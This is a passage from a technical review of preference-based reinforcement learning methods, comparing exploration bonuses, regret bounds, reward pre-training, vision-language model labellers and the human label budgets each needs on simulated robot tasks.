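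| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 85.8 | 85.2 | 56.1 | 65.6 |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 36.4 | 1.1 | 35.5 | 28.3 |
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 77.7 | 43.7 | 35.9 | 38.1 |
| Hammer | 10,000 | 29.9 | 14.8 | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| Average | | 76.1 | 62.6 | 60.8 | 61.6 |

The comparison used 10 to 15 runs per task, which gives stronger evidence than five would. *UBP2*'s lead over RUNE was statistically significant on eight of the ten tasks. Planning alone brought almost no advantage on average, so most of the gain came from the bonuses and the query rule. The comparison still favours *UBP2* somewhat, because its planning horizon was chosen separately for each task. On Sweep Into, raising the horizon from 7 to 11 cut its score from 36.4 to 15.0.

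An ablation with five runs per task removed one part at a time. The average score fell from 76.1 to 75.5 without the reward bonus, to 74.3 without the value bonus, to 69.8 without the dynamics bonus and to 69.3 without the query rule. Uncertainty about the reward, on which RUNE relies entirely, added the least. On Door Open the agent did better without the reward bonus, scoring 84.5 instead of 70.7, though results varied widely between runs. An agent with no prior data may gain more from learning how objects move than from learning what the teacher prefers.

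With images as input, the results were weaker. Both planning methods beat the model-free ones on Walker, but lost to them on Cheetah.

### Regret bounds for randomised exploration

Theorists measure exploration by regret, the total return an agent loses by not acting optimally from the start. A regret bound is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, which means the average loss per round approaches zero.

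Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove one for an agent that explores by deliberately misjudging its reward. In each round it does the following:

1. It fits reward weights $\hat{\theta}$ to all the labels so far.
2. It draws random weights $\tilde{\theta}$ around $\hat{\theta}$, which vary most in directions that past comparisons have barely tested.
3. It finds a policy that is nearly optimal for $\tilde{\theta}$.
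4. The teacher compares a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous policy.

Sometimes the random weights overrate untested behaviour. The agent then tries it, and the label shows whether it was any good.

The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, that the teacher follows the Bradley-Terry formula, and that some algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy for any given reward. After $T$ rounds, the regret is then, with high probability, at most

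$$R(T) = \tilde{O}\left(\sqrt{\kappa \, d^3 \, T}\right),$$

where $\kappa$ measures how flat the Bradley-Terry curve can become. Four times as many rounds roughly double the total regret, which halves the average loss per round. A variant that ignores performance during training finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best after $\tilde{O}(\kappa d^3/\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons. The bound for REGIME, which collects all its trajectories before asking for labels, contains $\kappa^2 d^2$ instead. The new bound is smaller when $\kappa$ is larger than $d$, leaving aside constants and logarithms.

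Earlier algorithms with such guarantees maximised a bonus for uncertainty about the difference between two whole policies. Finding the policy with the largest bonus is intractable even with few states and known dynamics. RUNE avoids this problem because its bonus is a sum of per-step rewards, which any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise. But that sum does not account for errors that cancel across steps. If two steps have opposite features, the learned reward may be uncertain at each step even though their total is known exactly.

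Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also give a version that needs fewer queries. It collects pairs of trajectories until they are expected to provide a set amount of new information, then chooses which to show the teacher. At each step, it picks the pair whose feature difference $x$ most increases the determinant of a matrix $V$ when $xx^\top$ is added to it, and updates $V$ accordingly. It stops once the determinant matches the value that querying every pair once would have given.

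For example, suppose $V$ starts as the identity matrix and the batch contains the differences $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$, $(0.5,0)$ and $(0,0.5)$. Querying all four gives a determinant of 27.6. Querying $(2,0)$, then $(0,2)$, then $(2,0)$ again gives determinants of 5, 25 and 45, so three answers are enough to exceed 27.6. Repeating a query helps because the teacher in the proof answers at random, with probabilities set by the reward.

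This version keeps the same regret bound up to a constant factor. It doesn't guarantee a large saving in queries, because any algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ needs a number of queries proportional to $T$ in the worst case. In a test on a simulated cart that balances a pole, it reached the highest return of the three versions with significantly fewer queries. With at most 150 scripted labels, the basic version performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

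The theory's setting differs greatly from PEBBLE's, where a deep reward network learns its own features and soft actor-critic isn't guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy. The factor $\kappa$ is an even larger obstacle to applying the bound. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the returns of two trajectories can differ by up to 200, and $\kappa$ is then about $e^{200}$, or more than $10^{86}$. The bound therefore shows how regret grows with $T$, but it can't be used to estimate how many labels a robot needs.

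### Without a fixed list of features

*Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (May 2026) drops the assumption of a finite list of features. It instead uses a known kernel, a function that measures how similar two state-action pairs are, and assumes that the reward and the transition probabilities belong to the space of functions the kernel defines and are not too complex within it. This means that similar pairs have similar rewards and lead to similar next states. The teacher again follows the Bradley-Terry formula and gives one label per episode, comparing two trajectories from the same start.

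The algorithm, PROSTO, also explores by adding random errors to the estimated reward. Before each episode, it draws two random functions, which vary most where past comparisons are least informative, and adds each separately to the estimate. Each resulting reward gives one policy to compare. A fixed bonus for the whole trajectory would not work because, when the agent chooses its first action, it doesn't know which states it will reach. PROSTO does use an ordinary bonus for uncertainty about the next state.

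For $K$ episodes of fixed length, the regret grows at most as

$$\tilde{O}\left(\kappa \, K^{\,1 - \frac{(\beta-1)^2}{2\beta(\beta+1)}}\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{2\nu}{d} + 1.$$

In this formula $\nu$ measures the smoothness of the functions and $d$ is the number of state and action variables. The exponent is always below 1, so the average loss goes to zero, but sometimes extremely slowly. At $\beta = 3$ the regret grows as $K^{5/6}$, and halving the average loss takes 64 times as many episodes. With 40 variables and $\nu = 2.5$, $\beta$ is only 1.125, and halving the loss takes about $10^{92}$ times as many episodes. The paper leaves open whether a better algorithm could improve the rate.

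The analysis includes no experiments with deep networks. It connects to them through the neural tangent kernel, which describes networks so wide that their internal features hardly change during training. PEBBLE's reward networks are far narrower and do learn features.

*UBP2* also proves a sublinear regret bound under suitable smoothness conditions. The proof replaces the neural ensembles with Gaussian processes, statistical models whose uncertainty has an exact formula, and assumes that the planner always finds the best plan. The bound is expressed in terms of the number of episodes and assumes a well-calibrated reward model, so it doesn't show how many labels are needed to train one. The paper acknowledges that finite neural ensembles may be less well calibrated than Gaussian processes.

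### When the bonus misleads the agent

Calibration matters because a bonus based on disagreement disappears when the networks make the same mistake. If all three have learned to reward a forward left leg, as in the earlier example, RUNE gives no bonus for trying something else. Liang and colleagues found similar performance with three, five and seven networks, which could mean three are enough or extra networks trained on the same labels add little independent evidence.

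Applying tanh to the networks' outputs can also hide disagreement. If the raw outputs for an unfamiliar state are 3, 4 and 6, their standard deviation is 1.25. After tanh, the outputs are 0.995, 0.999 and 1.000, and their standard deviation is 0.002. The agent then gets a near-maximal reward and almost no indication that this reward is uncertain.

A bonus can also be large where nothing useful happens. *SENIOR* plots where the arm went during training on the Door Lock task. By 200,000 steps, its agent was concentrating on the area around the lock, while RUNE's showed no clear focus there. Reward networks can disagree about any unlabelled movement, including ones that could never turn a lock. Labelling such a movement removes that uncertainty, but a large space always contains other movements the networks disagree about.

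SENIOR's bonus has the opposite weakness. It sends the agent back to places already in the preference data, so it helps little if the solution lies somewhere no clip has shown. The bonus also depends only on the hand's position, so a hand that hovers beside the lock gets the same bonus as one that turns the lock. Only the learned reward distinguishes the two.

Treating high uncertainty as a sign of danger would also be a mistake. In one test, *UBP2* reversed the sign of the bonus after training, so that the planner avoided uncertain behaviour. The score fell from 77.7 to 30.8 on Drawer Open and from 36.4 to 6.4 on Sweep Into. The paper suggests that its uncertainty estimates may be useful for finding new experience but unreliable as a measure of risk.

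## Using earlier data and other models in place of human labels

An agent can also start with information from outside its own training run, such as labelled data from other tasks, recordings of bad behaviour, or the judgement of a model trained on text and images from the internet. Ibarz and colleagues provided an early example by collecting demonstrations from a game tester. Obtaining any of this information takes resources that a method's label count often doesn't include.

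### Meta-learning a reward from related tasks

Many manipulation tasks have a similar structure, in which the hand reaches an object and moves it in some direction. A reward model that already represents this structure should need fewer labels for a new task. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) therefore trained a reward model on ten Meta-world tasks before the teacher gave any labels for a new one.

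They used an algorithm called MAML, which looks for a good starting point from which to learn each task. If $\psi$ are the weights of the reward model, $D_i$ the labelled comparisons from task $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ the usual cross-entropy loss, MAML minimises

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla_\psi \mathcal{L}(\psi, D_i),\; D_i\big).$$

The first argument of the outer loss is the weights after one training step of size $\alpha$ on task $i$, so the sum measures how well the model does on each task after that step. Suppose the earlier tasks include both opening and closing a window. Ordinary training on both would give the model contradictory labels, and it might learn a reward that ignores the window's position. MAML favours weights that represent the position so that a few labels can make the model reward either opening or closing.

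The full procedure is as follows:

1. Collect behaviour for each earlier task and label pairs of segments using that task's known reward.
2. Run MAML on these labels to find the starting weights.
3. At each feedback session on the new task, choose queries by disagreement and ask the teacher.
4. Reset the reward model to the starting weights and adapt it to all the new labels so far, in at most 40 steps. If it still predicts fewer than 95% of them correctly, continue with ordinary training.
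5. Train soft actor-critic on the adapted reward until the next session.

The repeated reset improves performance. A version that started with the same weights but then trained in the ordinary way generally beat PEBBLE but did worse than the full method.

Hejna and Sadigh tested six tasks that were not among the ten, with a scripted teacher and five runs each. Label budgets ranged from 200 for closing a window or a door to 2,500 for Sweep Into. The agent solved almost all the tasks with a success rate near 100%, and did at least as well as PEBBLE did with 20 times as many labels. Halving the budget made little difference on three of the tasks. Hejna and Sadigh ran PEBBLE without its exploration phase because they had found that the phase helped little with robot arms.

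The pre-training used far more labels than the method saved. Each of the ten tasks had 25 variations, with 6,000 comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million in total. The method saved an average of about 15,500 labels per task on the six new tasks, so it would take 97 such tasks to save as many labels as the pre-training used. If the earlier tasks already have reward functions, a program can produce the pre-training labels with little computation, whereas people labelling 750 comparisons an hour would need 2,000 hours. If the earlier tasks have policies but no known rewards, Hejna and Sadigh suggest generating labels by marking clips of the task's own policy as preferred to clips of other policies.

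### When the new task is different

Hejna and Sadigh expect that training a reward model from scratch would work better than adapting one when the new task is very unlike the earlier ones, but they did not test this. Their tests stayed fairly close to the pre-training data. In one, a simulated cheetah had to run at 1.5 metres per second after pre-training on ten other speeds, including 1.25 and 1.75. It learned this from about 100 labels, while PEBBLE did not come close with 1,000.

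Pre-training can encourage unnecessary behaviour even when the earlier task is related to the new one. When a person taught the robot to close a door, the pre-trained reward encouraged it to take hold of the handle first, although it could have slammed its arm into the door instead. Hejna and Sadigh think that pre-training constrained the reward model too much here. The human teachers in their simulated tests gave between 36 and 100 labels per run.

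They also trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real robot arm. At all four target positions, the arm or the block it pushed ended up closer to the target than with PEBBLE, but the average error still exceeded their own threshold for success. The average error was about 6 cm for both reaching targets, where the threshold was 2.5 cm, and 6 cm and 19 cm for the two pushing targets, where it was 5 cm.

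### Random behaviour as an example of failure

Related tasks with known rewards may not exist, but bad behaviour is easy to produce. Muslimani and Taylor, in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, use it to teach the reward model what failure looks like:

1. A random policy acts for 50,000 steps.
2. The reward model trains to give all these transitions the lowest possible reward, for example zero.
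3. The transitions also go into the replay buffer, and the agent trains briefly so that its behaviour changes.
4. The ordinary preference loop begins, and the teacher compares clips only of the newer behaviour.

The reward model can then give a low reward to twitching on the floor before the teacher answers any queries, so the teacher doesn't have to label it. The assumption that random behaviour is worthless holds better for some tasks than for others. On Cheetah, no random transition had a true reward above 0.007 out of a maximum of 1, but on Quadruped some had a reward close to 1. This is one reason to replace the zeros in the buffer later, as the method normally does.

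Muslimani and Taylor added their method to PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net on nine simulated tasks, with five runs each. With the same number of labels, it significantly improved final performance or learning speed in 23 of the 36 comparisons and never made either significantly worse. Chance alone would produce at most about four significant gains. The original methods also received the random data, so the gain comes from how the new method uses that data.

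These experiments show better performance for the same number of labels, but they don't give a single figure for labels saved. In separate tests that used numerical ratings instead of pairwise preferences, agents trained with as few as 60 ratings matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward.

A study with 16 participants supports the simulated results. Each person trained one agent with the new method and one with PEBBLE, giving 40 labels for the task of swinging up a pendulum or 48 for swinging up a pole on a moving cart. Three people did both tasks. The new method was significantly better on each task, in either final performance or learning speed. Muslimani and Taylor chose these tasks because they require few labels, so the study provides little evidence about harder tasks such as Quadruped.

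The random data take time to collect on a physical robot. At the pace of the four-legged robot described by Haarnoja and colleagues, 50,000 steps would take about 38 minutes. The method performed worse with 5,000 transitions than with 15,000 or 50,000. Old recordings can replace the random data. In three tests, data from a partly trained policy for another task, such as standing instead of walking, worked about as well as data from the target task. But the recordings have to show behavior that is bad for the new task, because they receive the lowest reward. If the teacher wants a robot to keep still, recordings of a motionless robot would be wrongly given that reward.

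### Reward models that predict what happens next

Every unlabelled transition shows what an action led to, but an ordinary reward model learns nothing from it. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022) proposes using this information. If people judge actions by their outcomes, a reward model that represents outcomes should generalise better from a few labels.

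In their method, REED, one part of the reward network turns a state and action into an encoding, a list of numbers. From this encoding, a small predictor estimates the encoding of the next state, and a single linear layer computes the reward. At each feedback session, REED trains the encoding on all the transitions in the buffer before the algorithm chooses its queries. These transitions come from the agent's own training, so REED requires no data beforehand, although *UBP2* describes it as using a pre-collected dataset.

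Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, tested two ways to train the predictor. The distillation version makes the predicted encoding $\hat{y}$ point in the same direction as the actual one, $y$, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\cos(\hat{y}, y).$$

A model can minimize this loss by giving every state the same encoding, which makes every prediction perfect but the encodings useless. The contrastive version trains the model to pick out the actual next state from a set of others, which is impossible if all encodings are the same.

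The table gives performance averaged over all of training, as a fraction of soft actor-critic's performance with the true reward. The results come from ten runs with an error-free scripted teacher.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive | Meta-Reward-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
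| Quadruped | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| Quadruped | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Cheetah | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | collapsed | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.66 | collapsed | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 | collapsed | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.28 | collapsed | 0.47 | 0.28 |

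The distillation version failed on both manipulation tasks, probably because it had found the useless solution. The contrastive version was more reliable, but it did worse than PEBBLE on Quadruped with 50 labels.

According to the paper's abstract, 50 labels give the same performance on the three locomotion tasks as 500 labels give existing methods. Against PEBBLE, this claim holds for the distillation version on Quadruped and nearly holds on Walker, but not on Cheetah. The abstract also reports a score of 83%, apparently for Quadruped with 50 labels. But in the table, REED's best score in that setting is 0.65, and the 0.83 is Meta-Reward-Net's.

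### Asking about imagined clips

A model that predicts the next state can also produce clips of behaviour that the robot has never carried out. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, present a method called MoP-RL, in which a person compares such clips:

1. The agent explores, either at random or with a bonus for unfamiliar states, and trains a model of the environment's dynamics on the result.
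2. If demonstrations are available, a policy learns to imitate them. The method runs this policy inside the model with different amounts of random action, and pre-trains the reward model to prefer the runs with less randomness.
3. A planner searches for good sequences of actions in the model, and the method saves some of the trajectories it tries, including poor ones.
4. The person compares pairs of these imagined trajectories, and the reward model trains on the answers.

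MoP-RL chooses the pairs whose answers should reveal most about the reward. It scores each pair by subtracting the average entropy of the reward models' separate predictions from the entropy of their average prediction. If three models predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the score is $0.693 - 0.448 = 0.245$. If all three predict 0.5, the score is zero, so this rule avoids such pairs, which entropy sampling can choose repeatedly.

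The method mainly saves steps on the real robot, and the person can reject dangerous behaviour before it happens. It also needs exploration data and sometimes demonstrations, but one dynamics model can serve several users who want different behaviour. The imagined clips are only as accurate as the model. If the model predicts that a block will slide when it would really tip over, the person labels something that would not happen.

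### A vision-language model as the teacher

A vision-language model accepts images and text and answers in text, so it can take over the labelling entirely. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, used one as the teacher in a method based on PEBBLE. A person writes the goal in a single phrase, such as "to open the drawer". The method draws pairs of still images at random from the agent's experience and sends two prompts for each pair:

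1. The first prompt asks what each image shows and whether the two differ in terms of achieving the goal.
2. The second repeats these questions with the model's answers, and asks for a 0 if the first image is better, a 1 if the second is better, or −1 if there is no difference or the answers are unsure.

The method discards pairs with an answer of −1. Putting both parts into one prompt lowered performance on three of four tasks. Asking for a score between 0 and 1 worked worse than asking for a comparison on all seven tasks. On Open Drawer, the model probably gave most images a score of zero, so the reward model learned to predict zero everywhere. A later paper, *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), argues for ratings over comparisons, so the best form of the question is not settled.

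The seven tasks were all simulated and included balancing a pole, opening a drawer, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water. On six of them, the vision-language model's labels worked at least as well as labels from the true reward. They worked better on Sweep Into, perhaps because the benchmark also rewards the robot for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require. The exception was folding a cloth. Gemini-Pro, the model used for the other tasks, performed poorly there, so GPT-4V replaced it, but a usage quota limited that run to 500 queries.

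This approach saves human time without making the agent more feedback-efficient. Each Meta-world run had a budget of 20,000 queries, or 40,000 prompts.

Besides writing the goal, Wang and colleagues moved the camera so that the object was near the centre of the image, started the gripper close to the object and made the robot's arm invisible in the images. The policy itself learned from exact positions supplied by the simulator. A real robot would need other software to remove the arm from the images and locate the objects.

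A single image also can't show how fast a robot is running. Wang and colleagues restrict their method to tasks where success is visible in an image or a sequence of images, and all their experiments used single images. Language models without vision can also provide feedback, as in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024). Someone then has to describe the states in words, which is practical for a queue of cars but hard for a crumpled cloth.

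### How often the answers are right

Wang and colleagues compared the labels with the true reward and found more correct than incorrect labels on every task. The labels were generally more accurate when the two images differed more in progress. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) tested several models on 100 image pairs per task. Gemini-2.0-Flash was right more than 70% of the time on every task, while GPT-4.1-nano was less accurate on most. Some small open models did well on individual tasks. For example, Phi-3.5-Vision-Instruct was right 90% of the time on milking a cow and shearing a sheep in Minecraft. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

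Labels that are right 70% of the time are still useful if their errors are random. When both answers are equally likely, each label carries 0.12 bits of information, compared with one bit for a label that is always right. About eight of these labels carry as much information as one perfect label, and needing that many may be acceptable when a machine supplies them.

Errors in models' preference labels are often not random. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) tested small vision-language models on four Meta-world tasks and found that at least 80% of their preferences were for the second image in a pair. If the second image is better in half the pairs, a model with this bias can't be right more than 70% of the time. Showing each pair in both orders and discarding contradictory answers would remove many of these errors, but it would take twice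 as many queries.

The same paper limits the damage from bad labels by using the learned model as a potential $\Phi$, a score for each state. The agent receives the true task reward plus

$$\gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

These bonuses largely cancel over a whole episode, so they can change how fast the agent learns but not which policy is best. When the labels were close to random, the agent did no worse than one trained on the task reward alone, whereas RL-VLM-F did worse. However, the method needs a true reward, even if that reward only registers success at the end.

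A few reliable labels may be more useful than many unreliable ones. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a few labelled pairs to generate labels for the rest of a fixed dataset. The generated labels were more than 90% accurate on six of the seven datasets listed, but only 67% accurate on Sweep Into.

Another option is to get more information from each question. Katkuri and colleagues ask the vision-language model to rank several images at once and train the reward model on the whole ranking. They use the Plackett-Luce formula, which treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining image. With predicted rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for three images, the probability of ranking them in that order is

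$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1 + e^0} \times \frac{e^1}{e^1 + e^0} = 0.665 \times 0.731 = 0.486.$$

A ranking of four images has 24 possible outcomes, so it can carry up to 4.6 bits of information, while a comparison of two images carries at most one bit. People find rankings harder to give than comparisons, but this matters less when a model does the ranking.

### What each method costs and saves

The savings below come from different tasks and baselines, so they don't show which method is best. The methods also need different amounts of preparation. REED can use the experience an agent collects anyway, while few-shot learning makes sense mainly for someone who already has many related tasks with known rewards.

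| Method | Needed beforehand | Effect on human labels | Tested on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot preference learning | Ten related tasks with known rewards, and 1.5 million computed labels | 20 times fewer than PEBBLE | Six Meta-world tasks, running at a set speed, a real robot arm | Earlier tasks can mislead the reward model |
| Pre-training on poor data | 50,000 steps of bad behaviour and the lowest possible reward | Better results from the same number in 23 of 36 comparisons | Nine simulated tasks, one of them also with human teachers, and one more with human teachers | Gives good behaviour a low reward if the data contain any |
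| REED | Nothing | About ten times fewer on Quadruped, less on other tasks | Locomotion and manipulation in simulation | Small gains in manipulation, and one version collapses |
| MoP-RL | Exploration data and, for reward pre-training, demonstrations | Mainly saves steps in the environment | Control tasks, including some with images | Imagined clips can be wrong |
| RL-VLM-F | A vision-language model, a written goal and suitable images | None needed, but up to 20,000 machine labels per run | Seven simulated tasks | Systematic errors, and no view of movement |

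## Tasks that have been learned, and how many labels they took

Researchers have tested most of these methods on two sets of simulated tasks. In the DeepMind Control Suite, bodies learn to walk and run, and in Meta-world, a robot arm learns to handle everyday objects. Every task comes with a reward function, which the scripted teacher uses to answer queries.

### What the agent observes and how researchers score it

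In the Control Suite, the agent usually observes numbers that describe its body, such as joint angles and speeds. In the three recurring tasks, Cheetah has to run, and Walker and Quadruped have to walk. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the highest possible return is 1,000.

The fixed episode length prevents the end of an episode from giving the agent information about the task without any label. In the simulated robotics tasks that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, an episode could originally end as soon as the robot fell over. They replaced these early endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn from comparisons.

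In Meta-world, the agent observes the positions of the robot's hand and the objects, and its actions move the hand and open or close the gripper. The score is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the object ends up close enough to its target. Lee and colleagues randomised the starting and goal positions in all their experiments, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a single movement.

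A partly correct reward model affects returns and success rates differently. A Walker that moves too slowly still earns part of the return, but an arm that always stops just short of the target has a success rate of zero.

### PEBBLE's results with a scripted teacher

On the three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 labels matched soft actor-critic (SAC) trained on the true reward, while Preference PPO fell short of PPO even with 2,100. Lee and colleagues ran each version ten times and also tested PEBBLE with 400 and 700 labels.

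Comparing each method with its own reference separates the quality of the learned reward from the strength of the underlying algorithm. Preference PPO could score lower than PEBBLE simply because PPO is weaker than SAC on these tasks. But Preference PPO also scored lower than PPO, which shows that learning from preferences reduced its performance too.

PEBBLE also matched SAC on all six manipulation tasks, but with much larger label budgets. The table converts these budgets into human time, assuming four seconds per answer.

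| Tasks | Label budgets | Time for the smallest | Time for the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, Cheetah, Quadruped | 400, 700, 1,400 | 27 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| Drawer Close, Window Open, Door Open, Button Press | 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 11 hours |
| Sweep Into, Drawer Open | 25,000, 50,000 | 28 hours | 56 hours |

These times cover a single training run. Ten runs with 50,000 labels each would take about 556 hours, or 14 40-hour weeks.

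Four seconds per answer is the middle of the range that Christiano and colleagues measured for clips of one to two seconds. They found that people need a while to understand even a very short clip, and that for longer clips the time per answer grows roughly in proportion to the clip's length. PEBBLE's manipulation segments are only ten steps long and the arm moves very little in them, so a person might have to replay them or watch them in slow motion.

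### Behaviours taught by people

Lee and colleagues also acted as teachers themselves. They watched pairs of one-second clips and taught three behaviours for which the benchmark has no reward function:

- a cart learned to swing a pole, with 50 queries
- Quadruped learned to wave a front leg, with 200
- Hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to do a backflip, with 50

At four seconds an answer, 50 queries take just over three minutes and 200 take about 13. The paper gives only an upper limit of one hour of human time per experiment. The researchers also taught variations, such as waving a different leg or spinning in the opposite direction. This is good evidence that the answers shaped the behaviour, since an agent that had learned to wave a leg by accident would not have switched legs on request.

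In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used 900 queries to train a hopper to backflip, land upright and repeat the movement. PEBBLE used one-eighteenth as many for its backflip, but neither team scored its result, and the hoppers and the required quality of the flips may have differed.

Bai and colleagues report four more behaviours, each trained by STAR with 50 human queries. A Walker marched with a lowered centre of gravity, one Cheetah prowled, another made a high jump, and a Hopper did a backflip. The evidence is videos and still frames, because there is no formula for scoring behaviours like prowling. Videos can show that 50 queries are sometimes enough, but not how often training succeeds.

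### A perfect score on one leg

The PEBBLE paper's strongest practical argument for human feedback comes from a task that already had a reward function. When Lee and colleagues trained a Walker on the Control Suite's own reward, it achieved the maximum score while walking on only one leg. That reward depends only on how high and upright the torso is and how fast the body moves forward, so a one-legged gait can earn as much as a normal one.

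This is an example of reward exploitation. With 200 human queries, the researchers trained a Walker that used both legs. The teacher only had to prefer the clips that looked right. Adding a term about leg movement to the formula instead would have required the researchers to notice the fault and then find a term that did not create a new one.

A scripted teacher could not have corrected the gait. It compares clips by their total benchmark reward, so it would not favor walking on two legs over walking on one if both earned the same reward. When PEBBLE matches SAC with 1,400 scripted labels, it has therefore learned what the benchmark reward counts as good walking, and its gait can still have flaws that the reward doesn't measure.

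The human-taught gait has no comparable score. The researchers judged it by eye, and they already knew which fault they wanted to avoid.

### How label budgets changed from 2017 to 2026

Later papers tested many of the same tasks with fewer labels, and some added other sources of information. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) starts from a rough reward based on prior knowledge and uses preferences to improve it. In its test with people, five volunteers answered 20 queries every 10,000 steps during the first 200,000 steps, or 400 in total. They also saw each segment's total reward above the clip, as a rough guide.

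*Preference VLM* (2025) combines human labels with labels from a vision-language model. *CRED* (2026) uses six questions per task, but it only learns how much a person cares about a few known features of a robot's path.

The table groups results by task. A dagger (†) marks rows that are not comparable with the others, because the method had extra information, solved a simpler learning problem or used a different kind of score.

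| Task | Method | Year | Labels | Teacher | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, running | PEBBLE | 2021 | 1,400 | scripted | matched SAC |
| | QPA | 2023 | 100 | scripted | 80% of SAC's return |
| | STAR | 2025 | 100 | scripted | 96% of the best performance |
| Window Open | PEBBLE | 2021 | 2,500 to 10,000 | scripted | matched SAC |
| | SURF | 2022 | 400 | scripted | matched SAC |
| | STAR | 2025 | 100 | scripted | 65% success |
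| | Meta-Reward-Net with SENIOR | 2025 | 250 | scripted | 90% success |
| | *Residual Reward Models* † | 2025 | 400 | five volunteers | faster and more successful than PEBBLE |
| Door Open | PEBBLE | 2021 | 2,500 to 10,000 | scripted | matched SAC |
| | Meta-Reward-Net with SENIOR | 2025 | 1,000 | scripted | 100% success |
| | UBP2 † | 2026 | 2,000 | scripted | 71% success, averaged over the whole run |
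| Sweep Into | PEBBLE | 2021 | 25,000 to 50,000 | scripted | matched SAC |
| | PEBBLE with RUNE | 2022 | 5,000 | scripted | 90% success |
| | STAR | 2025 | 4,000 | scripted | 81% success |
| | UBP2 † | 2026 | 5,000 | scripted | 36% success, averaged over the whole run |
| Backflip | Christiano and colleagues | 2017 | 900 | the researchers | repeated backflips, no score |
| | PEBBLE | 2021 | 50 | the researchers | backflip, no score |
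| | STAR | 2025 | 50 | people | backflip, no score |
| Several tasks | *Preference VLM* † | 2025 | 1,000, plus machine labels | human feedback and a vision-language model | matched PEBBLE with 2,000 |
| Robot paths | *CRED* † | 2026 | 6 | study participants | weights for known features |

On Window Open and Sweep Into, label budgets fell to about a tenth of their original size or less, although some of the newer methods succeeded less often. New algorithms explain only part of the drop. When Liang and colleagues tested PEBBLE in 2022 as a baseline for RUNE, it succeeded in 80% of attempts on Sweep Into and 94% on Drawer Open with 5,000 labels, so the original budgets of 25,000 and 50,000 were probably larger than necessary.

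Differences in clip length also distort the comparison. On Window Open, PEBBLE's smallest budget was 2,500 pairs of 10-step segments, which showed the teacher 50,000 steps of behaviour. SURF used about a sixth as many labels, but its 400 pairs of 60-step segments showed almost as much behaviour, 48,000 steps. *SENIOR* used a tenth as many labels as PEBBLE, and its 250 pairs of 50-step segments showed half as much behaviour, 25,000 steps.

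A scripted teacher can add up 60 rewards as easily as ten, but a person may need more time to judge the longer clip, so human time could fall by less than the number of labels. Christiano's team found longer clips more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. Reporting clip length and labelling time alongside the number of labels would make it easier to compare how much human feedback was used.

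Harder manipulation tasks still take thousands of labels. *UBP2* used 5,000 for Drawer Open and 10,000 for Hammer, which would take 5.6 and 11 hours at four seconds per label. Its success rate on Hammer averaged only 30% over the run. Its main label budgets came from earlier papers, so they don't show how few labels its method needs. For behaviours taught by people, the published label counts haven't fallen further since 2021. PEBBLE and STAR both used 50 queries to teach a backflip.

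### Learning from images

Most results in the table depend on a simulator that supplies exact positions and speeds. An agent that sees only images has to work these out while it learns what the teacher wants. Park and colleagues tested this with colour images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 21,168 numbers per observation. For these tests, including the one in which SURF learned Walker from 200 labels, they replaced SAC with DrQ-v2, an algorithm designed for images.

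Christiano and colleagues gave the reward model the four latest observations in their Atari experiments, because a single image doesn't show movement. The games took far more labels than the simulated robot tasks, but the two also differed in many ways besides their input.

Reward models can avoid part of the problem by using features from a network already trained on other images. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* tracks its reward model's uncertainty with a statistical filter, and the computation needed for each update grows with the cube of the number of observed values. The paper therefore replaces raw pixels with a pretrained network's summary of each image and reports promising results. If a summary had 512 numbers instead of the 21,168 in SURF's images, each update would need about 70,000 times less computation under this scaling.

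The same paper addresses robot data that lacks a reward for every step. Scripted teachers need those rewards, but real recordings often show only whether a whole attempt succeeded or failed. Two failures then look equally bad even if one came much closer, and a success does not show which part of the attempt mattered.

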